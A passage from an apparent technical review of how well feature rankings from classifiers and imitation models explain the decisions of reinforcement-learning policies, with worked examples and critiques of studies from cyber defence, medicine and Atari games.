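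It is also hard to know which part of ADESSE helped, because players saw the list, the heatmap and the arrows together, and the arrows alone show the recommended route several steps ahead. No round had the arrows without the list, or advice without an explanation, so the study offers no evidence that the short list of inputs made players faster or happier. The researchers also recorded how often players followed the advice, but did not report the result.

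Schleibaum and colleagues did not test whether the listed variables drive the advice. The closest they came was asking players to rate whether the explanations helped them understand how the adviser computes its advice, which measures the players' impression. A direct test would change a listed variable, run both models and check whether the recommended move changed. LIME does something similar to produce its maps, since it perturbs the inputs and observes the advice. The maps therefore address what drives the advice more directly than ADESSE's list does, although players liked them less. But LIME is unstable, so its maps may be inaccurate, and Schleibaum and colleagues did not compare how accurately the two methods identify what drives the advice.

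### A classifier in front of a cyber-defence policy

The upstream predictor in Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, is a classifier in the strict sense. It estimates how far an intruder has got into a company's computer network, in a type of slow, stealthy attack that proceeds in stages from reconnaissance to the theft of data. The underlying defence system comes from Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, and works as follows:

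1. It combines computer logs and security alerts into a graph that records which programs, files and connections affected which others.
2. A neural network condenses the graph into 128 numbers, called an embedding.
3. The classifier takes the sequence of embeddings so far and outputs a probability for each of six attack stages and for normal activity.
4. The policy receives these probabilities, the latest embedding and its own previous action. It then picks a defence, such as blocking an address or cutting a computer off from the network.

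The embedding reaches the policy both through the classifier and directly, so even a perfect explanation of the estimated stage would omit any information the policy gets directly from the embedding.

DeepXplain explains the two models separately. For the classifier, it searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to keep the predicted stage likely, and retains the graph's top-ranked nodes until they account for at least 90% of the total importance. It also computes which earlier moments affected the prediction most. For the policy, it computes

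Aᵢ = |∂π(a | b) / ∂bᵢ|

where b is a running summary of everything the system has observed and Aᵢ is the sensitivity of the chosen action's probability to entry i. This attribution concerns the action, which ADESSE's SHAP list does not. But each entry of b may mix stage probabilities, embeddings and past actions, so a large Aᵢ does not point to any one input that a security analyst would recognise.

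Phan and Bauschert then bring the two explanations together by changing the policy. During training they add a penalty

‖φ_policy − φ_XAI‖²

where φ_policy is the policy's attribution, scaled to sum to one, and φ_XAI is a similar set of numbers built from the important parts of the graph and the stage probabilities. The policy therefore earns more in training if it is sensitive to the same evidence that supports the stage prediction. This is an unusual answer to the problem of borrowed explanations: if the classifier's explanation does not fit the policy, train the policy until it fits better.

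The resulting policy also stopped more attacks before they reached critical stages, averaging 89.6% over ten runs compared with 84.7% without the explanation terms. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.887 to 0.915. With the penalty removed but the other explanation term kept, it was 0.900.

The evidence on the explanations is weaker. The explanations' "confidence" score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but the training objective rewards this score directly, so an increase is expected. Fidelity rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Phan and Bauschert measured it by removing the parts of the input that the explanation named and recording how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. This is better evidence because it tests whether the prediction depends on those parts. However, they do not report separate figures for the predicted stage and the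 chosen defence, so the score does not show whether the named evidence determines what the policy does. They did not test the explanations on analysts.

Phan and colleagues compared the original system with a "stage-unaware" version, which stopped 76.7% of attacks instead of 84.7%. The two versions differed in the reward, which weights security and cost differently at each attack stage in the full system but uses the same weights throughout in the stage-unaware one. By Phan and colleagues' description, the stage-unaware policy still received the stage probabilities. The eight-point drop therefore shows that the stage-specific reward helped in training, but gives little information about how much the trained policy relies on the classifier's output.

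### A relapse classifier next to a treatment policy

The ulcerative colitis study by Li and colleagues has both a relapse classifier and a treatment policy, so at first it looks like another chain, or a case where a classifier chose the policy's inputs.

They trained seven kinds of classifier on 1,181 patients and tested them on 96 patients from another hospital. Logistic regression did best, with an AUC of 0.783 in cross-validation and 0.710 at the other hospital. They used gain from a boosted-tree model, permutation importance and SHAP to find out what drives relapse. The table gives the six inputs with the highest SHAP values, plus haemoglobin, which the policy also receives.

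| Input | Mean absolute SHAP | Gain | Permutation | Input to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication adherence | 0.699 | 0.081 | 0.108 | yes |
| Faecal calprotectin (gut inflammation) | 0.358 | 0.047 | 0.038 | yes |
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | 0.347 | 0.049 | 0.034 | yes |
| Dose of the herb Coptidis Rhizoma | 0.341 | 0.048 | 0.032 | no |
| Partial Mayo score (symptoms) | 0.311 | 0.052 | 0.022 | yes |
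| Albumin (blood protein) | 0.284 | 0.038 | 0.017 | yes |
| Haemoglobin | outside the top 12 | – | – | yes |

Adherence comes first by all three methods. The order below it varies, and the symptom score is second by gain but fifth by SHAP.

Five of the policy's six inputs are among the top six predictors of relapse. Six variables picked at random from the 21 would include fewer than two of the top six on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. Still, the inputs may not have been chosen from the ranking. Li and colleagues never say they were, and describe them as the patient's current inflammatory and nutritional profile. A doctor might well choose the same measurements as the important ones in colitis. Clinical judgement would also better explain the two differences between the lists. Haemoglobin is an input despite its low rank, and it belongs in a nutritional profile. The herb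 dose is a top-six predictor but not an input, and it is part of what the policy decides, since the policy's action is to reduce, keep or intensify the herbal treatment.

There is no chain from the classifier to the policy either. Some passages refer to the predicted probabilities feeding a dosing policy, but the equations leave them out. The policy maximises

Q(s, a) − κ · b(a) · g(s)

where Q is the expected reward, b(a) the burden of the treatment, g(s) a term for how quiet the disease is and κ the weight of the penalty. For use in a clinic, Li and colleagues propose showing the doctor the relapse probability together with the policy's recommendation. The two models would run side by side, with several inputs in common.

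Even the inputs that the classifier and the policy share have somewhat different roles. The classifier uses measurements from the start of the study to predict relapse within a year, while the policy uses the measurements at each visit and its reward depends on remission at the next one. Li and colleagues also selected logistic regression for the predictions but ranked the inputs using attributions from nonlinear models.

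The paper has better evidence about the policy, taken from the policy's own output. Li and colleagues divided the patients into three equal groups by calprotectin. The policy recommended intensified treatment for 47.4% of the lowest group, 76.0% of the middle group and 89.4% of the highest. This is consistent with a policy that responds to calprotectin but doesn't prove it, because calprotectin rises and falls with other signs of inflammation that the policy also receives. The paper gives no such breakdown for adherence, the top predictor of relapse, so a reader can't tell whether adherence has much effect on the policy's recommendations.

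### Passing credit back through the chain

Where a real chain exists, it's possible to calculate attributions for the final output instead of the prediction. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, do this one model at a time. With a single intermediate score, their rule for comparing a case with a baseline case amounts to

credit of xᵢ = (credit of xᵢ for the score ÷ total change in the score) × credit of the score for the output

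In one simulation, a bank decides on loans using a fraud score, a credit score and some information of its own. When only the bank's model was explained, the two scores came out as very important, which would tell a rejected applicant little. Tracing that importance back to the scores' own inputs revealed factors such as the time since the applicant's last missed payment. The method doesn't require the companies that own the scores to reveal their models to the bank, and it was much faster than treating the whole chain of models as one black box.

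The rule is approximate and can assign credit wrongly. Between a cool, still machine and a hot, vibrating one under the same light load, the fault probability rises from 0.03 to 0.93, with vibration contributing 0.60 and temperature 0.30. If the final output is 1 when the policy intervenes and 0 when it lets the machine run, the rule gives vibration two-thirds of the credit and temperature one-third. Exact Shapley values for the whole chain give vibration all of it, because temperature never takes f across 0.5. The rule divides the credit in proportion to each input's effect on the score, which is wrong when only part of the change in score affected the policy's decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks some guarantees of exact Shapley values, and suggest exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

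Another difficulty is that when a variable reaches the policy by both routes, a single number for it combines their influence. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) instead assigns credit to the links between variables. In its example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, both of which depend on the season. Some methods give the season no credit because the model doesn't use it directly, and another gives it all the credit because everything else follows from it. Assigning credit to the links shows how much influence passes along each one.

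Suppose the engineer also connects the machine's temperature sensor directly to the policy, which now slows any hot machine that it would otherwise have run. Temperature's link to the classifier gets no credit for the action, because temperature never moves f across the threshold. Its direct link to the policy gets credit whenever a still machine is hot. A ranking of the classifier's inputs would put temperature second, as before, and the engineer might conclude that it affects the decision by raising the fault probability.

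Wang and colleagues need a causal graph of the variables before they can calculate anything. The designers of a system like ADESSE already know which inputs go to which model, so they can fill in that part of the graph. To add the links among the inputs, such as the effect of rain on demand for taxis, they need knowledge of the world outside the system.

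## Explaining a policy through a classifier trained to imitate it

Anyone who can record what a policy observes and does can train an imitation classifier. Tracing credit through a chain of models takes much more information, because an engineer has to know which model feeds which. That difference probably explains why researchers have used imitation classifiers on policies for tasks as different as prescribing drugs and playing Ms Pac-Man.

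### From recorded actions to a list of variables

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record each state together with the action it chose.
2. Train a simpler classifier to predict the action from the state.
3. Measure the action agreement between the classifier and the policy, preferably on states left out of the training.
4. Rank the classifier's inputs, for example by impurity or SHAP.
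5. Report the top few as the variables behind the policy's decisions.

For the machine, the record can cover all sixteen states. A decision tree trained on it splits first on vibration, because the policy always runs a machine that isn't vibrating, and then splits the vibrating machines by whether a part is in stock. The tree matches the policy in every state. If we measure impurity as the chance that two randomly drawn cases have different actions, vibration accounts for 60% of the total reduction in impurity, stock for 40%, and temperature and load for none. This list is correct, unlike the ranking of the fault classifier's inputs.

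### Which states to record

Most studies train the classifier on recordings of the policy's own episodes. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this. A policy that balances a pole well keeps it almost upright, so nearly all the recorded states look alike, and the few in which the policy corrects a wobble have little influence on the decision tree. The tree also gets no examples of what to do in states the policy has learned to avoid.

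One of the three training algorithms in *ReShap*, A2C, produced two extreme cases. Its Ms Pac-Man policy chose a single action in all 173,506 recorded states, and its Road Runner policy did so in all 278,159. The trees that imitate these policies each consist of one leaf, so they agree with the policies perfectly but contain no variables to rank.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 30,000 training states:

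- They recorded the policy's own episodes.
- They drew random points from a box somewhat larger than the region the policy visits, and recorded what the policy would do at each one. Some random points are physically impossible. A pendulum's state, for instance, includes both the sine and the cosine of one angle, and these can't vary separately.
- They started with 20,000 states from the policy's episodes and trained a tree. They then let the tree control the task, picked 1,000 of the states it reached, labelled them with the policy's actions, and trained again. After each round they added another 1,000.

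The iterative method did best in tests on seven control tasks, and its trees often achieved higher returns than the networks they were trained to imitate. This helps if the aim is to replace the network with a tree, as Engelhardt and colleagues intend, but it is less helpful for explaining the network. In each round the method keeps the tree with the highest return, which may not be the one that copies the policy best, and a tree that reliably achieves higher returns than the network must choose different actions in some states.

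For an explanation, the states the policy visits are a sensible place to start, because they contain the decisions people want explained. A tree that will replace the policy also needs examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. Wider sampling is useful even for an explanation, because it includes unusual combinations of values that help to separate variables that normally move together.

### Trees, forests and straight lines

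A tree's maximum depth limits how many variables it can use, because each split uses one variable and a tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 splits. For the machine, a tree of depth 1 can split only on vibration, which gives 75% agreement. The depth limit then keeps stock off the list, even though the policy checks the stock before every repair.

In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the policy receives four inputs. Engelhardt and colleagues mention an earlier method that got a perfect return in a short version of this task with a tree of depth 1, which can use only one input. So one input is enough to balance the pole for that long, but the network that the tree was trained to imitate may well use all four.

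Engelhardt and colleagues also trained oblique trees, in which each split compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Oblique trees can be shallower than ordinary ones, but they are harder to read, and even a shallow one can use many variables. In one of the study's more surprising results, a tree of depth 2 lands a simulated spacecraft, a task with eight inputs. A tree of that depth could use at most three of the inputs with ordinary splits, but all eight with oblique ones.

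A random forest usually imitates the policy better than a single tree, and averaging over many trees makes the ranking of inputs more stable. But hundreds of trees are too many to read, so the user sees only the ranking. A single tree also gives the rule that led to each predicted action, but it is sensitive to small changes in the training data.

The simplest imitator is linear, with a coefficient for each input, and it works naturally for two actions. For more than two, some studies number the actions, fit one linear regression to the numbers and round its output. If run is 0, slow is 1 and repair is 2 in the machine example, the regression has coefficients of 1.5 for vibration and 0.5 for stock, and its rounded output matches the policy in every state. If repair is 0, run is 1 and slow is 2 instead, agreement falls to 50% and vibration's coefficient becomes zero, although vibration decides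 whether the machine runs. Since the numbering is arbitrary, ranking inputs by these coefficients means very little. Logistic regression avoids this problem by giving each action its own weighted sum of the inputs and choosing the action with the highest sum.

### Two forests for heart patients

In the coronary heart disease study, Guo and colleagues trained one random forest to predict which of 500 drugs the doctors had prescribed each day and another to predict which the policy recommended. Both forests used the whole test set, which covers 28,417 days in hospital. These were the ten most important inputs for each:

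| In both lists | Doctors only | Policy only |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | Weight | Haemoglobin |
| White blood cell count | Creatinine | Albumin |
| Urine output | Blood urea nitrogen | Partial thromboplastin time (clotting) |
| Platelet count | Ionised calcium | Lactate dehydrogenase (tissue damage) |
| Coma score | | |
| Age | | |

The paper's main text doesn't report how accurately either forest predicted the prescriptions. This is a serious gap, because if a forest predicts them poorly, its importance scores describe the forest's own rule rather than the one that produced the prescriptions.

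The forests also lacked the patients' diagnoses, which the policy receives. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that diagnoses matter. Guo and colleagues trained a version of the policy without them and compared its recommendations with the doctors' prescriptions. Of all the drugs that either one chose, the share that both chose fell from 31% to 22%. The forests' rankings can't include diagnoses, and some of the diagnoses' influence may show up under variables correlated with them. For example, the effect of a kidney diagnosis could appear as importance for urine output.

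Similar lists of influential variables can accompany quite different decisions. The doctors' list and the policy's shared six variables out of ten, but the doctors and the full policy agreed on only 31% of the drugs. Some overlap is also unsurprising because the training objective gave 60% of its weight to copying the doctors.

### SILVER and its successors

A more elaborate line of work begins with Shapley values for the policy itself. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced the method now known as SILVER:

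1. Record the states from 100 episodes of the trained policy.
2. For each state, compute how much each input contributed to the policy's action. This gives a vector of Shapley values, Φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ).
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For two clusters with centres μᵢ and μⱼ, find the boundary point, the vector X that makes the difference between ‖X − μᵢ‖² and ‖X − μⱼ‖² as small as possible.
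5. Look up the states that the boundary points came from and fit a linear function to them.

The idea is that the policy is almost undecided at a boundary point, so these states show where one action gives way to another. For CartPole, one of the resulting rules is to push the cart left if

−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 > 0

and right otherwise. Here x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity.

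Li and colleagues derived such rules for policies from three training algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. In CartPole, all three rules earned the maximum return of 500 in ten test episodes. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the rules for PPO and A2C did better than the original policies, and the rule for DQN did slightly worse. The rules' returns also varied less between episodes. Li and colleagues don't report how often the rules choose the same actions as the original policies, so it's unclear whether the rules copy those policies or are just good at the tasks. Equal returns are weak evidence of copying in CartPole, because many different rules can reach 500.

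SILVER was designed for two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026; first appeared October 2025) extended it to Ms Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which serve as the input variables. With this many actions, a point between two clusters may also lie close to a third, so one can no longer tell from its position which action the policy would take. Qian and Zhao therefore ran the policy on each boundary state and used its action as the label. They then fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the labelled states.

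One boundary point for each pair of actions gives only 36 training examples for Ms Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18. This is very little data for learning to choose among that many actions. In Ms Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO policy in 82.9% of states but played much worse than the policy. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with the DQN policy in only 54.7% of states but earned more than the policy did.

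*ReShap*, from November 2026, drops the boundary points and trains the imitator on every state from 1,000 episodes. It still computes the policy's Shapley values, but they no longer affect the imitator. It also adds the spacecraft task, LunarLander, whose eight inputs are physical quantities such as height and speed. The table gives the imitators' returns as a percentage of the original policy's, excluding the two A2C policies that always chose the same action.

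| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

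Linear regression fails because it has to predict arbitrary action numbers, as in the machine example. In the last row, the tree agreed with the DQN policy in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the logistic regression earned almost twice the policy's return and the tree earned less than half. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a replacement, but agreement should come first when explaining the original policy, since an imitator that nearly doubles the return has clearly not copied the policy's weaknesses.

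The scores are also for the full trees, while the printed trees show only the first three levels to stay legible. In the two Atari games, even a complete tree would explain little to a player, because its conditions have the form "feature 13 is at most 0.81" and nobody knows what feature 13 represents.

Qian and Zhao wrote both *ReShap* and the 2025 extension, with Pengfei Guo as a third author on *ReShap*. The two papers share the Atari games, the design of the network that compresses the screen, and much of their text. However, *ReShap* doesn't cite the 2025 extension, which came first, and is presented as a direct extension of SILVER. It is better read as a revision of the same project than as independent support for it.

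Both papers include a user study. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, showed them four Ms Pac-Man states and a decision tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. The participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so a high score would show that people can read the tree, whether or not the tree matches the policy.

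*ReShap* describes a study with the same design and 50 participants, and gives the results only as charts. The study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. Both the features and the magnitudes fit the tree in the 2025 paper. *ReShap*'s own tree first tests feature 13, for which the questions give no value, so participants could not have taken the first step. The study therefore seems to be about the older tree, and it is poor evidence for the new method.

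### Relevance for each action

These methods usually produce one ranking for the whole policy. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, instead measure relevance separately for each action. Inductive logic programming searches for a short set of if–then rules that reproduces recorded examples, using conditions that the researchers define in advance. In one test, two robots fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The conditions describe what the robot is carrying and the positions of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot.

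The measure, called feature coverage, is

coverage of a feature = conditions that mention it / all conditions in the rules

The rules for a single action have their own coverage scores. The paper prints ten rules for one of the robots, and counting their conditions, without the comparisons of distance, gives these shares:

| Conditions about | All rules | Forward | Left | Right | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
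| The robot's own load | 42% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 33% |
| Requested shelves | 33% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Delivery points | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% | 17% |
| The other robot | 12.5% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Delivery points tie for last in the overall ranking but make up half the conditions for turning right. A policy-wide list of two variables would leave them out. Veronese and colleagues report a similar gap after averaging over both robots and repeated training runs. Requested shelves matter much more for the load action, which picks up or puts down a shelf, than they do on average across the policy. The same problem must affect the coronary study, whose single list covers decisions about 500 drugs.

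The rules imitate the robots poorly, though. When a robot takes an action, the rules recommend the same action at most about 30% of the time, up from about 8% early in training. Even this figure overstates the match, because the measure doesn't penalize recommending an action when the robot does something else. The rules for loading match the robots better than those for movement, so we can have more confidence in the relevance scores for loading. Coverage also counts a condition equally whether its rule applies constantly or almost never.

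### Whether agreement reveals the variables

Even if an imitator agrees with the policy almost everywhere, we can't infer that the two use the same variables. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, rely on this inference in PolicyExplainer, a tool that answers questions about a policy with rules taken from a decision tree trained to imitate it. They trained trees on the complete list of states and actions for three tasks: driving a taxi, stacking boxes and choosing HIV drugs. They deliberately let the trees overfit, reached at least 99% agreement in each task, and concluded from this that the explanations were highly accurate.

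The inference is valid if the imitator matches the policy for every possible combination of input values, as the tree does for the machine, but real records seldom contain every combination. Suppose again that the machine has a second vibration sensor that has always agreed with the first, and that the fault classifier uses only the first. One tree might split on the first sensor and then on stock, while another uses the second sensor in place of the first. Both match the policy in every recorded state, so which one the engineer gets depends on how the training software breaks ties. The second tree's top variable is one the policy ignores. If the second sensor fails and always reads zero, the policy's decisions don't change, but this tree now predicts "run" for every machine, and its agreement with the policy falls from 100% to 50%.

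A forest trained on the same record would probably contain trees of both kinds and divide the importance between the sensors. Its ranking would look less one-sided, but it would still assign importance to a sensor that the policy doesn't use.

Rankings can differ even when no inputs are correlated. A tree that splits on stock first and vibration second also matches the machine's policy in all sixteen states. Its impurity shares are 80% for vibration and 20% for stock, compared with 60% and 40% for the original tree. Its rule for a still machine also includes the stock, which doesn't affect that decision. SHAP avoids this problem because two trees with identical outputs have identical Shapley values. But it doesn't solve the problem with the sensors, where the two trees would give different outputs whenever the readings differed.

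A study of human judgement suggests that, in practice, models that imitate the same behaviour equally well often give different explanations of it. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several types of image network to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures looked. Several reached about 80% of the best score possible given the noise in the ratings. Retraining one type of network from a new random start usually gave similar maps of the important image regions, but maps from different types agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well. These networks imitated people instead of a policy, but explaining a policy through its imitator relies on the same kind of inference. Re Depaolini and Hasson regard such explanations as weak evidence of how people judge.

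The warehouse robots provide slight evidence of the same pattern in reinforcement learning. During training, the two robots' rules increasingly recommended the same actions in the same states, but the rules themselves did not become much more alike. This comparison probably overstates how much the variables differ, because Veronese and colleagues count two rules as different even if they differ only in a distance.

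For LunarLander, *ReShap* reports Shapley values for the policy as well as the imitators' coefficients, so an imitator can be compared with the policy directly. Vertical speed has the largest Shapley values for the DQN policy, but in the linear regression that imitates this policy, it has the smallest coefficient of the eight inputs, at 0.03. Coefficients depend on units, so they don't strictly rank the inputs, but the coefficient for horizontal speed is 0.94. This regression crashed the spacecraft, so the mismatch shows only that a bad imitator can give a very misleading ranking. A mismatch in a good imitator would be harder to notice because its behaviour would show no sign of the problem.

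A defender of imitation classifiers could argue that most people mainly want to know what the policy will do, and a near-perfect imitator can tell them. This is a good argument for familiar states, where an engineer could rely on the tree with the wrong sensor for years. If a classifier agrees with the policy in 99% of states held out of its training, it should mispredict about five decisions in a typical 500-step episode, whichever variables it uses. Its errors don't build up, because the policy stays in control and keeps visiting the kind of states the classifier learned from.

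But an engineer who reads in a list of variables that the second sensor matters most may replace it first, or expect the machine to stop when that sensor's reading changes. Both responses depend on what the machine does when the two sensors disagree, and the record contains no such states.

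## How a short list leaves out variables the policy uses

A variable missing from the list is harder to catch than a sensor listed by mistake, because an engineer can check a listed sensor but doesn't know which missing variable to look for. Variables go missing in at least seven ways, and most of them leave a sign that an engineer can find without running the policy.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

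Many of the classifiers behind these lists predict an outcome, such as a fault or a relapse, whereas the policy chooses between actions. Different variables can matter for these two tasks. Medical statisticians call a variable prognostic if it indicates how a patient will do regardless of treatment, and predictive if it indicates which treatment will work better. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) gives age as a likely example of a prognostic variable and hormone receptor status in cancer as an example of a predictive one.

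*Ranking Biomarkers Through Mutual Information* (2016) separates the two by their coefficients. In a simplified version with two treatments, t = 0 and t = 1,

expected outcome = Σ βⱼxⱼ + t · (c + Σ δⱼxⱼ)

A variable is prognostic if its β is not zero and predictive if its δ is not zero. The difference in expected outcome between the treatments is c + Σ δⱼxⱼ, because every β cancels out. A variable with a large β and a δ of zero can therefore rank first for predicting the outcome but be irrelevant to the choice of treatment.

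A classifier that isn't given the treatment can also rank a variable at zero even if that variable determines which treatment is better. This happens when the variable's effects in treated and untreated patients cancel out. *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in observational data* (2022) simulates such a variable. In the formula, the effects cancel when half the patients receive each treatment and δ = −2β.

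Wade, Pindale and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Prediction of Optimal Treatment Allocation Between Electroconvulsive Therapy or Ketamine*, looked for variables that predict outcome and variables that affect the choice of treatment in 470 patients with depression. A random forest predicted each patient's lowest symptom score during treatment. SHAP ranked severity before treatment as the most important input to this prediction, substance abuse sixth, emotional instability seventh and age ninth. A list of the top five would have left out the last three, but all three affected which treatment the forest favoured. With age, for example, it favoured ketamine for patients between about 40 and 60 and electroconvulsive therapy for older ones.

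The forest explained only 16% of the variation in scores, so its predictions about which treatment would work better are tentative. Patients who received the treatment predicted to work better did not do significantly better overall. Among the 27% of patients with the largest predicted difference, those who received that treatment scored 1.6 points lower, which is less than the clinically meaningful change of about 3.5 points.

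An engineer can spot this problem by checking the classifier's label. If the label is an event rather than an action, the ranking shows which inputs most influence the prediction of that event. *Developing a data-driven algorithm for guiding selection*, a study of treatments for adolescent depression, notes that outcome predictors improve the forecast but aren't needed to tell which treatment is better. One remedy is to report separately which variables predict the outcome and which help tell which treatment is better, as *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) does for a trial of acupuncture for headaches.

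### The two errors in the machine's list

At a cut-off of 90% of total attribution, SHAP shortens the machine's list to "V and T". The table compares each variable's share of the attribution with the number of states in which switching that variable alone changes the action.

| Variable | Share of SHAP attribution | States where switching it changes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration (V) | 64% | 16 of 16 |
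| Temperature (T) | 32% | 0 of 16 |
| Load (L) | 4% | 0 of 16 |
| Spare part in stock (P) | not ranked | 8 of 16 |

The list omits P because P reaches the policy without passing through the classifier, even though P determines whether the policy chooses repair or slowing down whenever the machine vibrates. The list includes T, which never moves the fault probability across the threshold. Someone who knows V and T can predict at most 12 of the 16 actions, no more than from V alone. Replacing T with P would let them predict all 16, so the problem is how the variables were ranked rather than the length of the list.

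An engineer who has both models' specifications can find a variable like P without computation, by looking for inputs to the policy that aren't inputs to the classifier. Such inputs cannot be in the ranking.

To address the threshold problem, the engineer can compare how much a variable changes the prediction with how far the prediction is from the threshold. Cooling a hot, vibrating machine under a light load lowers its fault probability from 0.93 to 0.63, still well above the threshold of 0.5. A neural policy has no written threshold, so the engineer would have to vary the prediction and see when the action changes.

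The top-ranked variable can be the irrelevant one. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes/no inputs and a system that acts if the score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

When all three inputs equal 1, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. But A₃ adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for the system to act. A list of one variable would include A₃ and omit A₁ and A₂, which determine the decision. Shapley values computed for the decision instead of the score are 0.5 for A₁, 0.5 for A₂ and 0 for A₃.

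They found a similar mismatch in real data from a charity's mailing campaign. One model predicted whether a household would donate, another predicted how much, and the system mailed the 5% of households with the highest product of the two predictions. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the second model, but it was part of all six sets of changes that would have taken the household off the mailing list. A variable for male veterans was among the top-ranked inputs but was in none of the six sets.

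### Shared credit, combinations and rare states

Correlated variables can be left off a short list because the attribution is split among them. Suppose the machine has four vibration sensors that always give the same reading, and the classifier gives each a coefficient of 0.15 in place of the single 0.60. Each sensor then has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.075, or 16% of the total, while temperature keeps its 32%. If the engineer lists only variables with at least 20% of the total, the list contains only temperature, even though vibration accounts for 64% of the attribution and still determines whether the machine runs. The problem may be worse with an imitation classifier, since it can use one sensor where the policy uses another.

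The list covers less than a third of the total attribution here, which is a sign that it leaves out variables the policy uses. A correlation table then shows which of the dropped variables are related, and the engineer can add up their attributions before shortening the list. A rule that keeps variables until they cover 90% of the total would have retained all four sensors but produced a longer list.

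Testing one variable at a time doesn't solve this problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also simulated a lender that rejects applicants with a predicted default risk above 23%. Its inputs include the upper and lower ends of the applicant's credit-score range, which are almost the same measurement. For one rejected applicant, raising both ends to the average would have led to approval, but raising either one alone would not have. An analyst who changed them separately might conclude that the credit score was irrelevant.

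A variable can also get no credit because it matters only in combination with others. In another of their examples, the system again acts if the score is at least 1, but the score is

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

When all three inputs equal 1, the score is 1 and the system acts. Changing A₃ to 0 makes the score 0, so the system doesn't act. Yet the Shapley value of A₃ for this decision is zero. Of the six orders in which the inputs can be revealed, A₃ switches the decision on in two, switches it off in two and has no effect in two. Ranking inputs by absolute Shapley value doesn't help, because these effects cancel within a single case, before anyone takes the absolute value. SHAP interaction values, which Wade and colleagues used to find out how age and treatment combine, can reveal such effects because they assign credit to pairs of inputs.

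Averages over a dataset also hide variables that matter only in rare states. If a yes/no input is true in 1% of cases and adds a fixed amount to the output, its Shapley value in those cases is about fifty times its mean absolute value. A gap that large is a clear reason to examine the variable more closely, but it appears only if the dataset includes some of the rare cases.

### Small effects that add up

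A classifier usually predicts one step or one fixed period, whereas a policy is trained to maximize return over a whole episode. Load comes last in every ranking of the machine's inputs. But suppose a heavy load causes an extra fault with probability 0.04 at each step, independently of earlier steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one extra fault is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. A policy trained on the return would have reason to respond to load, perhaps by slowing the machine slightly at every step, but a list based on single-step predictions would leave load out.

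An engineer should suspect this problem when the classifier's period is much shorter than an episode. Comparing full-episode returns with and without the variable would show whether small effects accumulate.

Some delayed effects work through later actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chains in which A enables B and B causes C. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, training soldiers now makes a later attack possible. Thirty people who watched trained agents play the game wrote 240 explanations of what the agents did, and these mostly mentioned a future action that depended on the current one. A ranking of the current inputs cannot include that future action.

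### Policy confounding

Training can change how much a policy depends on each variable. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed that a policy's own behaviour creates correlations between variables. The policy can then come to rely on fewer variables than the task requires, or on different ones. They call this policy confounding.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, crosses a small maze and must finish at the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

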